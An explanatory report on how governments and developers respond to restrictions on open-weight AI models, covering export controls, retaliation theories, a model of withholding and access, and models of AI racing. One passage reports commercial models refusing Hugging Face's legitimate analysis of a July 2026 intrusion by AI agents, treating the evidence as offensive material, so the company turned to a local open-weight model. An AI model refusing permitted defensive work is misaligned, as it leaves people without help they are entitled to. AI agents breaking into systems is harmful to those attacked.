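# How states and developers respond when other countries restrict open-weight AI models

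## What is being restricted, and what would count as a provoked response

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify on their own machines. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. Since early 2025, some governments have barred their officials from using Chinese models, the United States has twice moved to limit foreigners' access to American ones, and China has proposed export licences for its most advanced systems. Each measure affects governments, companies and users in other countries, who may retaliate, copy the measure, find another supplier or do nothing. People disagree about whether such restrictions provoke hostile responses, and the answer depends partly on what a state has restricted and what counts as a response.

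### Weights, open release and remote access

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Developers first write its structure, the architecture, in ordinary computer code, but at this stage the model's output is close to meaningless. They then train the model by passing large quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until the output becomes useful. Training produces a file of these numbers, which governments care about more than the code around it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, explains that architectures are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, whereas the weights of an advanced model take thousands of advanced chips and several months or more to produce.

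A developer who releases a model openly posts the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, under a licence that may be more or less permissive. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, treat openness as a gradient and note that few developers also publish the training data and training code needed for a model to be fully "open source". A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Users get answers from it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, but they don't receive the weights.

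The provider of a closed model can refuse a request, suspend a customer or block a whole country, and later restore access. A developer who has published a model's weights loses that control. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that users can retrain a released model on new data, compress it or merge it with others, all for far less than the cost of training one from scratch, and that adversaries can use the same methods to remove its safeguards. Copying the weights takes only basic computer technology, and BIS concluded that if they leaked even once, stopping their further spread would be difficult. A government can still forbid its agencies to run a published model, or stop the developer from publishing the next one, but it cannot retrieve the copies, so restrictions on open-weight models mainly affect future versions.

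### Who supplies the leading models

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users compare and rate the answers of different models. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Meituan) ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 came from the French company Mistral. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report these rankings, warn that developers can game such leaderboards, but Chinese developers had by then also slightly overtaken American ones in downloads. In October 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) still listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the important suppliers.

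The leading closed models, by contrast, come mostly from American companies. This division of the market makes software licensing a foreign policy issue. A country that restricts foreign open-weight models mostly restricts Chinese companies, however its rule is worded. If China restricts exports of weights, it affects developers nearly everywhere, including in the United States, who have built products on Chinese models. Those developers keep the copies they have, but they depend on China for newer models. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the Chinese government's support for open release, which has helped the sector substantially, may not continue.

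### Four policies

States have four broad ways to intervene, and the policies differ in whom they injure.

| Policy | What the state does | Instance | Reach and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound restriction | Limits the use of foreign models at home | Australia's order against DeepSeek products, February 2025 | Government systems and devices only |
| Outbound restriction on weights | Limits the transfer abroad of model weights made at home | China's draft export catalogue, October 2026 | Draft, with interim registration already in force |
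| Outbound restriction on closed models | Limits foreigners' use of a model served remotely | US limit on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Lifted by early July 2026 |
| Dominant developer policy | Concentrates support, computing power or permission in one national company or project | None known | — |

On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems. Private citizens and companies could still use them. The order names a developer and sets no technical threshold.

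On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology instead proposed requiring licences to export the core technology, including weights, of models above certain thresholds of size, training or ranking. The draft does not cover technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) stresses that exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies while the ministries consider comments. Shivam gives the comment deadline as 15 November 2026.

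The American measure of June 2026 concerned access to models, not the location of their weights. The Commerce Department asked the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report. The department lifted the restriction within a few weeks; a trade digest from the Shenzhen city government, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), lists the withdrawal in its 6 July issue. Nobody could have reversed a release or theft of the weights in this way.

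A dominant developer policy would require a government to pick a single company or project and give it something the others cannot have, such as most of the country's computing power or sole permission to train models above a certain size. Subsidizing several competing national firms does not qualify. No state is publicly known to have adopted such a policy, so evidence on how rivals would react is indirect. The other three policies have at least a short record.

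### The US diffusion rule of January 2025

The most elaborate attempt so far to control weights was the short-lived US *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, setting worldwide licensing and country-by-country allocations. It also added an entry to the US list of controlled goods and technologies, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset), but not the collection and preparation of data. BIS used the number of operations as a stand-in for capability because performance tends to rise with the computing power used in training, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

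Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would deny applications by default, except for exports to 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those places could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It placed no new limits on using models remotely through apps or APIs, because BIS wanted foreigners to benefit from advanced models without holding the weights.

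Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that, for the time being, publication's benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. The exemption also covered published models that someone had modified with up to 2 × 10^25 operations of additional training, or more if the best open models had advanced far enough.

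A further clause exempted closed models less capable than the strongest open-weight model from the licence requirement. BIS reasoned that no one would have cause to steal a closed model if a better one could be freely downloaded. The exemption applied regardless of the open model developer's nationality, so a Chinese laboratory that published a sufficiently strong model would have released American companies from licensing every closed model below it. Each time open models caught up, fewer closed models would have needed a licence. Outbound controls of this design restrict exports only while the restricting country has closed models more capable than the best open-weight models.

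The rule's controls on model weights never bound anyone. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria when it published the rule, and exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Any foreign reaction was therefore to a rule that had been announced but never enforced, and it is hard to tell how much of that reaction was to the control on weights and how much to the chip allocations.

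### What a government or company can do in response

The possible responses run from words to lasting changes of policy.

- Protest: the government objects in public and does nothing else.
- Retaliation in kind: it takes a costly measure against the same sort of product, for instance by barring the other country's AI models.
- Retaliation in another sector: it takes a costly measure against something else, such as mineral supplies or the business of foreign companies on its soil.
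- Imitation: it adopts a similar rule, which may apply to all countries and not only to the one that moved first.
- Hedging: it builds or buys alternatives so that no single foreign supplier can cut off access.
- Alliance: it joins other states to pool models, computing power or rules.
- Accommodation: it changes its own conduct to satisfy the restricting state, or bargains for an exemption.
- No response: it carries on as before. Nobody announces this, so accounts built from news reports will undercount it.

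Companies have a similar range, except that retaliation in the sense used here is an act of state.

A state can respond to restrictions in several ways at once. In August 2026 China responded to a series of American measures, including the Federal Communications Commission's bans on foreign-made drones, routers and other equipment and a ban on imports from 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese centre for trade-control information, describes five countermeasures. Tighter controls on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) for drones bound for the United States came close to retaliation in kind. China also acted in other areas by putting seven American companies on a sanctions list, suspending factory inspections by American certification bodies and opening a security investigation that covers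 printers and copiers. A state that buys few AI models from the country that restricted it has few AI imports to cut off in return, so a search for retaliation that covered only AI policy would miss many responses.

A response can also be provoked without being hostile, as when a supplier cuts a country off and the country starts training its own model as a result.

### When a response counts as provoked

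A response is provoked if, without the earlier restriction, the government or company would not have made it, or would have made it later or in a weaker form. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the restriction, but five kinds of evidence can help infer it. A sequence of events from June 2026 shows how much each kind can establish.

On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies it regards as supporting China's armed forces. China's foreign ministry protested the next day and promised "necessary measures". CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026) records that on 22 June China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, and the finance ministry barred government purchases of products from 46 American defence contractors and other firms.

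The timing suggests that the listing provoked the bans, which came two weeks later, after an explicit warning. But timing alone is weak evidence, because the United States and China restrict each other so often that almost any measure by one follows some measure by the other within weeks. Timing is stronger evidence against provocation. If a government had drafted its measure before the foreign restriction appeared, that restriction did not cause it.

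Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that MOFCOM cited national security and obligations such as non-proliferation, which suggests that the listing was not retaliation. In August, however, the ministry said that American measures had left it no choice but to retaliate. Officials have reasons to misrepresent their motives either way, because claiming provocation excuses a measure they already wanted, and denying it protects negotiations in progress. An open declaration of retaliation is still fairly strong evidence that a measure was provoked, while silence or a routine justification is much weaker evidence either way.

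The economic cost to the responder also separates retaliation from gestures, though it does not show why a government accepted that cost. A government that hurts its own exporters to hurt a foreign company probably wants to send a message, since it has no other visible gain. Chinese sellers lost ten customers under the June export ban. The purchasing ban probably cost Beijing almost nothing, because American defence contractors are unlikely to have had much Chinese government business to lose.

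Whether a measure counts as provoked depends on what other motives could explain it, and AI restrictions have many. MOFCOM has defended its October draft as a safeguard against misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities", in the words of Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk classes most of the proposed controls as protecting either intellectual property or state security. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted by the Associated Press, sees the controls as a response to Western sovereignty requirements on AI and other technologies. All of these explanations can be true at once. The more a measure serves the ordinary interests of whoever adopted it, the more evidence is needed to call it provoked.

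The last test, what happened where no restriction was imposed, comes closest to the definition and is the hardest to apply. One version compares countries. If states that no supplier has ever threatened are also building national models, restrictions do not explain the building. Another version compares periods. China first published its catalogue of controlled technologies in 2001 and, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, so another revision in 2026 can be explained without a foreign cause. The scale of that revision might still have one, since the 2025 revision added one technology and the 2026 draft would add forty. But the earlier revisions were not all free of foreign pressure, which makes them a flawed baseline. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*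 (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok.

The tests do not add up to a score. China's August measures were provoked on any reading, because the ministry named the American actions it was answering. The June measures probably were too, given the warning and the short interval. When a government denies any link and has good reasons of its own to act, as with the October draft, only a comparison with what it would otherwise have done can show whether it was provoked.

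## Theories of why a restriction would or would not provoke a response

Any judgement about whether a restriction provoked a response depends partly on a theory of how governments behave. Some of the main theories imply that a state that loses access to a technology will look for alternatives, or will take precautions that alarm the state that imposed the restriction. Others imply that a serious rival would have done these things anyway, or that it has no worthwhile response.

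### Chokepoints and the incentive to leave

Trade and communication networks tend to grow around a few heavily used hubs, because new users join the service that others already use, and each one makes the hub harder to avoid. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, linked roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a state with authority over such a hub can use it against others, which they call "weaponised interdependence". The state can collect the information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and limit or penalise others' use of it (the "chokepoint effect").

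Besides jurisdiction over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner to cooperate. The United States and its allies achieved both effects in financial messaging. Over the internet, the United States achieved only the panopticon effect, because it could oblige American companies to hand over data but had no institutions for making them cut other states off. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because there are so many sellers.

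Users rely on a foreign service as long as it is worth more to them than the risk of being cut off. When a government cuts one user off, the others, including those it never threatened, see that risk as higher and have more reason to look for alternatives. Farrell and Newman write that the initial American decision to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains "appears to have precipitated" a major rethink in Beijing about foreign chips. Western threats to expel Russia from SWIFT may also explain its interest in alternative payment systems, and the European Union and China built their own satellite-navigation systems alongside American GPS.

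If adversaries left a network, it would probably erode slowly. Farrell and Newman think it could erode faster if American allies left, because Western European countries control some of the important hubs or could credibly build replacements. But they decline to predict which strategy a threatened state will choose, so their theory is hard to refute. Isolation, counter-pressure and building a rival network would all fit it.

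### Weights that users already hold

A closed model is a hub of this kind, because its provider sees what users type and a government can order the provider to shut them out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes such an order, which the US government gave in June 2026. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the two models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the most capable models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

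Neither effect applies to a user who runs downloaded weights on private machines. Hugging Face, the hosting site, benefited from this after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models through APIs, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the evidence as offensive cyber material. The company finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so no outside provider saw the evidence.

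Users who have downloaded an open-weight model still rely on its supplier for newer ones. The supplier's leverage over them is small on the day of the cut-off and grows with each release they miss. They also need hardware to run large models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its open-weight Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that two countries control about ninety per cent of frontier computing power. A government cannot recall released weights, just as earlier governments could not recall encryption software, but it may still be able to restrict chips.

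The theory therefore only partly fits a limit on weights. It implies that users will search for alternatives more slowly and with less effort than after losing a closed model, because they still have a working copy they can build on. The theory barely fits an inbound ban, because a state that bans a foreign model withholds access to its own market, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate source of power. Developers who give their weights away lose little revenue when a foreign government stops using them, though they may lose paying customers for their hosted service and some of their chance to set a technical standard.

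### The security dilemma

A state may also react to a measure that does not harm it today because of what the measure might make possible later. In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, steps that one state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe, even if nobody intends to attack. The others take precautions, and the first state sees those precautions as hostile. Governments that are sure of their own good intentions make this mistake easily. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it. China says its draft export controls are a safeguard against malicious users, which makes it easy to infer that anyone who objects has bad intentions.

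The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with fifty cents of defence. If the rival spends an extra $10 billion, the state adds $5 billion, the rival responds with $2.5 billion, and total extra spending levels off at about $20 billion. If it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, each round is bigger than the one before.

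A state's response also depends on whether it can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade a neighbour, so building one causes little alarm, whereas a tank can be used to protect a border or cross it. States that only want to keep what they have can coexist fairly easily when defence takes fewer resources than attack and is recognisable as defence. When attack takes fewer resources and the two look alike, even peaceful states end up behaving like aggressors.

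Australia's order banning DeepSeek from government devices is very easy to recognise as defensive, because it took no capability away from China and gave Australia no new means of attack. Extending the ban to private companies, or pressing other countries to adopt one, would be harder to interpret, because a government might do so out of fear of espionage or to shrink China's AI industry.

Outbound controls are more ambiguous, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders patch them and attackers exploit them. A state that keeps its best models at home may be preventing misuse or saving a weapon for itself, and outsiders cannot easily find out which. Evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full AI-run attempt on a simulated company network costs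 about £65, and they think the advantage may shift towards attackers until defenders deploy AI on a similar scale. But the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and the centre found AI-run attacks fairly easy to detect. If attackers do gain the advantage, a rival has more reason to fear a withheld model. Similar reasoning about a state that backs one dominant developer appears in formal models of AI races and in proposals to deter a rival's project by threatening to sabotage it.

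The security dilemma explains less about governments that restrict trade to help their own companies, or that actually want to dominate others. For example, Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s because it believed Hitler had limited grievances, and the concessions made matters worse.

### The case for denial

Supporters of restrictions can accept much of this and still think the danger of provocation is overrated. Denial works if it delays the rival's access to the technology, even if the rival resents it. A delay of even a few months could give defenders time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a July 2026 assessment in which British and American government testers reported results on 41 test problems built on flaws in a browser engine. The most capable closed models ran code of their own choosing on an average of 20 problems, while Kimi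 K3 did so on none. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, but an attacker who had stolen the weights could remove those too.

The delay that denial causes is getting shorter, however. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in the same month that leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. Commey notes that the institute's estimate of this gap for most of 2025 had been six to ten months.

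A determined rival might also have acted without the restriction. China's government promotes domestic chips, software and models to reduce its reliance on foreign ones. A state that is already building as fast as its money, talent and chips allow cannot build faster in response to a foreign restriction. Much of what looks like a response would then be an existing plan that the state now justifies by citing the restriction. This argument is strong for China but weaker for American allies, many of which were content to buy American services and had no comparable programme under way.

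Targets also often have no easy way to retaliate. A country that trains no leading model has none to withhold, and few countries can afford to start, since the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Retaliation in another sector would hurt the target's own exporters. Hubs are also hard to displace in the short and medium term, as Farrell and Newman stress, so the government that imposed the restriction may get what it wanted long before anyone stops relying on those hubs.

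The main disagreement is over whether the rival was already doing all it could. If Farrell and Newman are right about ZTE, Beijing had not been doing all it could to make its own chips, and American pressure led it to try harder. Denial would then have delayed China but made it a stronger competitor later. A government might accept that result if it expects the next year or two to be decisive, but probably should not if it expects a long rivalry.

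### Sanctions between rivals and between allies

A target's response also depends on whether the sender is an ally or an adversary. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) examines economic coercion, which he defines as disrupting exchange, or threatening to, unless the target meets a stated political demand. Both governments weigh the immediate losses from a breakdown and the effect on future disputes, because a concession gives the other side something of value and makes the target look like a soft negotiator. Adversaries expect many more disputes, so the sender is quicker to impose sanctions and the target is slower to yield. Allies expect few, so the sender is more hesitant to impose sanctions, but the target tends to concede more when it does.

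Drezner illustrates the pattern with two cases. The UN sanctions that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition forced it out. Israel faced much lighter pressure when the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees over housing in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused to yield and lost the 1992 election, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements. Two contrasting cases prove little, but Drezner also tests the argument statistically and on Russia's dealings with fourteen other former Soviet republics.

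Most AI restrictions carry no demand, so they are not coercion in this sense. Australia, for example, never offered to readmit DeepSeek if Beijing changed a policy. Retaliation usually does carry a demand, at least an implicit one, to lift the restriction or not to impose another. Drezner's reasoning then applies with the retaliating state as the coercer. It implies that China should be quick to retaliate against the United States but should get little in return, and that an American ally that loses access to a model should be more inclined to ask for an exemption.

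Farrell and Newman see allies as the users best able to leave a network, while Drezner sees them as the targets most likely to yield. Both claims can be true if an ally yields in the current dispute and builds an alternative before the next one.

The record of AI restrictions that took effect is also likely to exaggerate resistance, because it leaves out cases in which the target conceded after a quiet warning. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that if a target would rather concede than endure sanctions, it has good reason to do so while they are still only a threat. Most successful coercion should therefore end before sanctions begin.

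### Whom does withholding delay?

The denial argument assumes that withholding a model delays the people who would misuse it. Commey tests this assumption with a mathematical model. A laboratory already has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four release policies:

- keep the system behind controlled access;
- give it to selected defenders for a set period, then publish the weights;
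- publish the weights at once, with default safeguards;
- publish them at once with minimal restrictions.

Three groups might use the system. If the laboratory withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can often steal the weights, train another model on the system's outputs or download a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack these options and become a threat when access is easy. Defenders, the many scattered software maintainers and security teams who would use the system to find and fix flaws, often lack these options too.

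Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per year of doing so. Commey writes these rates as λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders, and the average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 and 0.70, which mean average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. Later access counts for less than earlier access, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group's total discounted time with the capability is then

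λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)),

or about 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Because this expression rises with λ, withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey calls this access inversion.

The laboratory may still be right to withhold the system if there are many opportunistic attackers or if they do serious damage. Publishing immediately raises a group's expected capability t years later by q × e^(−λt), where q measures how useful the system is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. At the baseline rates and with equal usefulness, publication adds 0.39q to adversaries' capability after one year and 0.50q to defenders'. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly all of q because they would have found almost nothing by themselves.

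Commey ranks the policies by adding the benefits of wider access, such as privacy and competition, and subtracting harm and a one-off loss for releasing weights that cannot be recalled. In a simplified version, there is often a threshold for λ_S, the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, above which publication is better than controlled access. Early access for defenders helps only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year head start gives defenders about an 11 per cent chance of deploying in time, and an unlimited head start barely raises that chance.

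At the baseline, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards, and both do clearly better than permanent control. Commey then varies thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards comes out best in 43.6 per cent of them, the head start in 31.3, controlled access in 18.3 and minimally restricted publication in 6.8. Commey chose the ranges and nobody has measured the real rates, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access comes out best in 32.3 per cent of cases when the ranges are wider, almost level with publication with safeguards, and in 7.7 per cent when they are narrower.

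The assumed benefits of openness affect the result at least as much as the speed of substitution. Controlled access comes out ahead in 31.5 per cent of cases when those benefits are smallest and in 6.5 per cent when they are largest. The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, which overstates how quickly people could use a model that needs 64 accelerators.

Commey's model leaves out retaliation. Its most important simplification for the question of provocation, however, is that adversaries do not search harder for substitutes when a restriction tightens. Farrell and Newman's theory implies that they would. A state that has lost access once will probably spend more on substitutes, which raises λ_S and weakens the case for withholding, so a restriction could undermine itself without any hostile act by the rival. Commey shows that if the rival already has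 an adequate substitute, withholding leaves its capability unchanged and deprives defenders of a tool. Control is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm.

### When retaliation pays

Retaliation costs the state that carries it out, so a government needs to expect some gain from it. It may retaliate to deter the next restriction. Suppose, using invented figures, that state A has just restricted state B, and B expects a 60 per cent chance of a further restriction that would cost it $20 billion. Retaliating now would cost B $4 billion and, by its estimate, reduce that chance to 30 per cent. If B holds back, its expected loss is 0.6 × 20, or $12 billion. If it retaliates, its expected loss is 4 + 0.3 × 20, or $10 billion, so it retaliates.

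| Change to the invented example | Expected loss if B holds back ($bn) | Expected loss if B retaliates ($bn) | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 | Retaliate |
| Retaliation cuts the chance only to 45% | 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Hold back |
| B has alternatives, so the next restriction would cost only 10 | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Hold back |
| A will not be deterred, and the chance stays at 60% | 12 | 4 + 12 = 16 | Hold back |
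| Retaliation cuts the chance only to 45% but costs just 1 | 12 | 1 + 9 = 10 | Retaliate |

B retaliates only if doing so lowers the chance of a new restriction by more than B's loss from retaliating divided by the damage the restriction would do. In the original example that threshold is 4/20, or 20 percentage points. Having alternatives halves the damage and so doubles the threshold to 40 points, which is more than B's retaliation can achieve. Hedging can therefore replace retaliation, and a state whose developers already hold copies of a model has less reason to retaliate when it is restricted. Measures by which a state loses little need to deter very little to be worthwhile, which may be part of the appeal of gestures like China's purchasing ban on American defence contractors.

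If A takes B's retaliation as proof of hostility, the chance of another restriction could rise above 60 per cent, and B would have accepted losses only to make its position worse. But a state that expects many disputes with A might deter several restrictions by retaliating once. Domestic politics can also push a government to retaliate even when the expected losses outweigh the gains.

### What each theory predicts

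Nearly every theory here is consistent with a state training its own model after losing access to a foreign one. More specific observations can distinguish between the theories.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponised interdependence | Users of foreign closed models hedge after a cut-off, even in countries it did not affect, and continue after access returns | Hedging stops when access returns, or is equally strong where nobody relied on foreign services |
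| Security dilemma | Governments react more to controls on models with hacking or military uses than to bans on official devices, and credible reassurance calms them | Reactions track lost revenue, and reassurance makes no difference |
| Denial | The rival's spending and timetable stay on their earlier course while its models fall further behind | The rival speeds up compared with similar states that faced no restriction |
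| Drezner's conflict expectations | Rivals hold out or retaliate even at some cost, while allies bargain for exemptions, often before a measure takes effect | Allies resist as stubbornly as rivals |
| Commey's withholding model | If attackers have more routes to a substitute, a restriction leaves small defenders without an equivalent for longer than well-funded attackers | Defenders find substitutes just as fast despite having fewer routes |
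| Retaliation as deterrence | Retaliation is more common where the target has few alternatives and a cheap way to hurt the other side | States with plenty of alternatives retaliate just as often, at the same cost |

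## Arguments about backing one dominant developer

A government that fears losing an AI race can hold back its rival or strengthen its own side. A dominant developer policy strengthens its own side by favouring one national company or project over all others. There is no known instance of such a policy, so the debate about how rivals would react consists mostly of models and arguments.

### What a state could gain

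One reason to merge laboratories is to protect model weights from theft. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them, and probably access to the government's best protection. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out this case and its weaknesses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as people at nearly all mental tasks.) A merged project would be a more valuable target, so thieves would try harder and start earlier. If it grew larger than the separate laboratories combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to guard. Governments could instead require strict security from several companies, or supply it themselves. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skills and would have a stronger motive.

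In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, doubt that any arrangement could prevent espionage by a superpower. They note that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Removing them would send much of that talent abroad, and closing every other route for espionage could take years.

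A merger would also pool computing power, so the combined project could train larger models sooner and extend its lead over foreign competitors. It might then race less, because a state with a long lead can slow down without falling behind when its systems become dangerous. But bureaucracy and the loss of competition could eliminate the advantage. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

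The remaining argument for backing one developer is that companies in the same country would no longer skip safety work to beat each other. Forethought expects some benefit but perhaps not much, since teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's systems for faults and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

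### How a merger would look from abroad

A foreign government would see chips and researchers moving into one protected project but could not tell why. The same steps would suit a state seeking more time for safety or one seeking supremacy, so the policy is a clear case of the security dilemma.

The government's other policies would affect how rivals interpret the merger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a racing state as one that acts mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a state's priorities are to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow everyone else's. A government that merged its laboratories while restricting exports of chips or models would appear to be doing both.

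Some advocates of an American lead have also stated ambitious military aims. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.) Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

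A rival that accepted this reading could merge its own laboratories or put more effort into stealing the project's work. It could also try to slow the project down. Forethought gives the example of a blockade of Taiwan, on which the West depends for advanced AI chips.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

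A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, because the project succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success to another's by e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

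s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). It falls when μ is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. It rises with enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a merger reduces the risk only if enmity does not rise enough to offset the smaller number of teams.

For example, suppose two countries have two laboratories each, μ is 1, and enmity starts at 0.6. These figures are invented, and the results follow from the formula.

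| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate laboratories | 4 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 58% |
| One country merges its two, and attitudes stay the same | 3 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 44% |
| One country merges its two, and enmity rises | 3 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Both countries merge | 2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Both countries merge, and enmity reaches its maximum | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |

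The first merger cuts the risk by 14 percentage points if it alarms nobody, but doesn't reduce it at all if enmity rises by a third. Once both countries have merged their laboratories, domestic racing ends, but the race between the two states alone still produces a risk of 38 to 50 per cent.

The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, whereas two American companies presumably fear each other less than they fear a Chinese one. It also assumes that a merged team draws its capability from the same range as before, so pooling chips brings no advantage. It leaves out negotiation, theft and attacks. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race between two states directly, and varies how much each knows, how far safety reduces performance and how hostile the two are.

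Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams and μ and e both set to 1, the risk is 50 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, and 67 per cent when each team knows either its own capability or every team's. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows.

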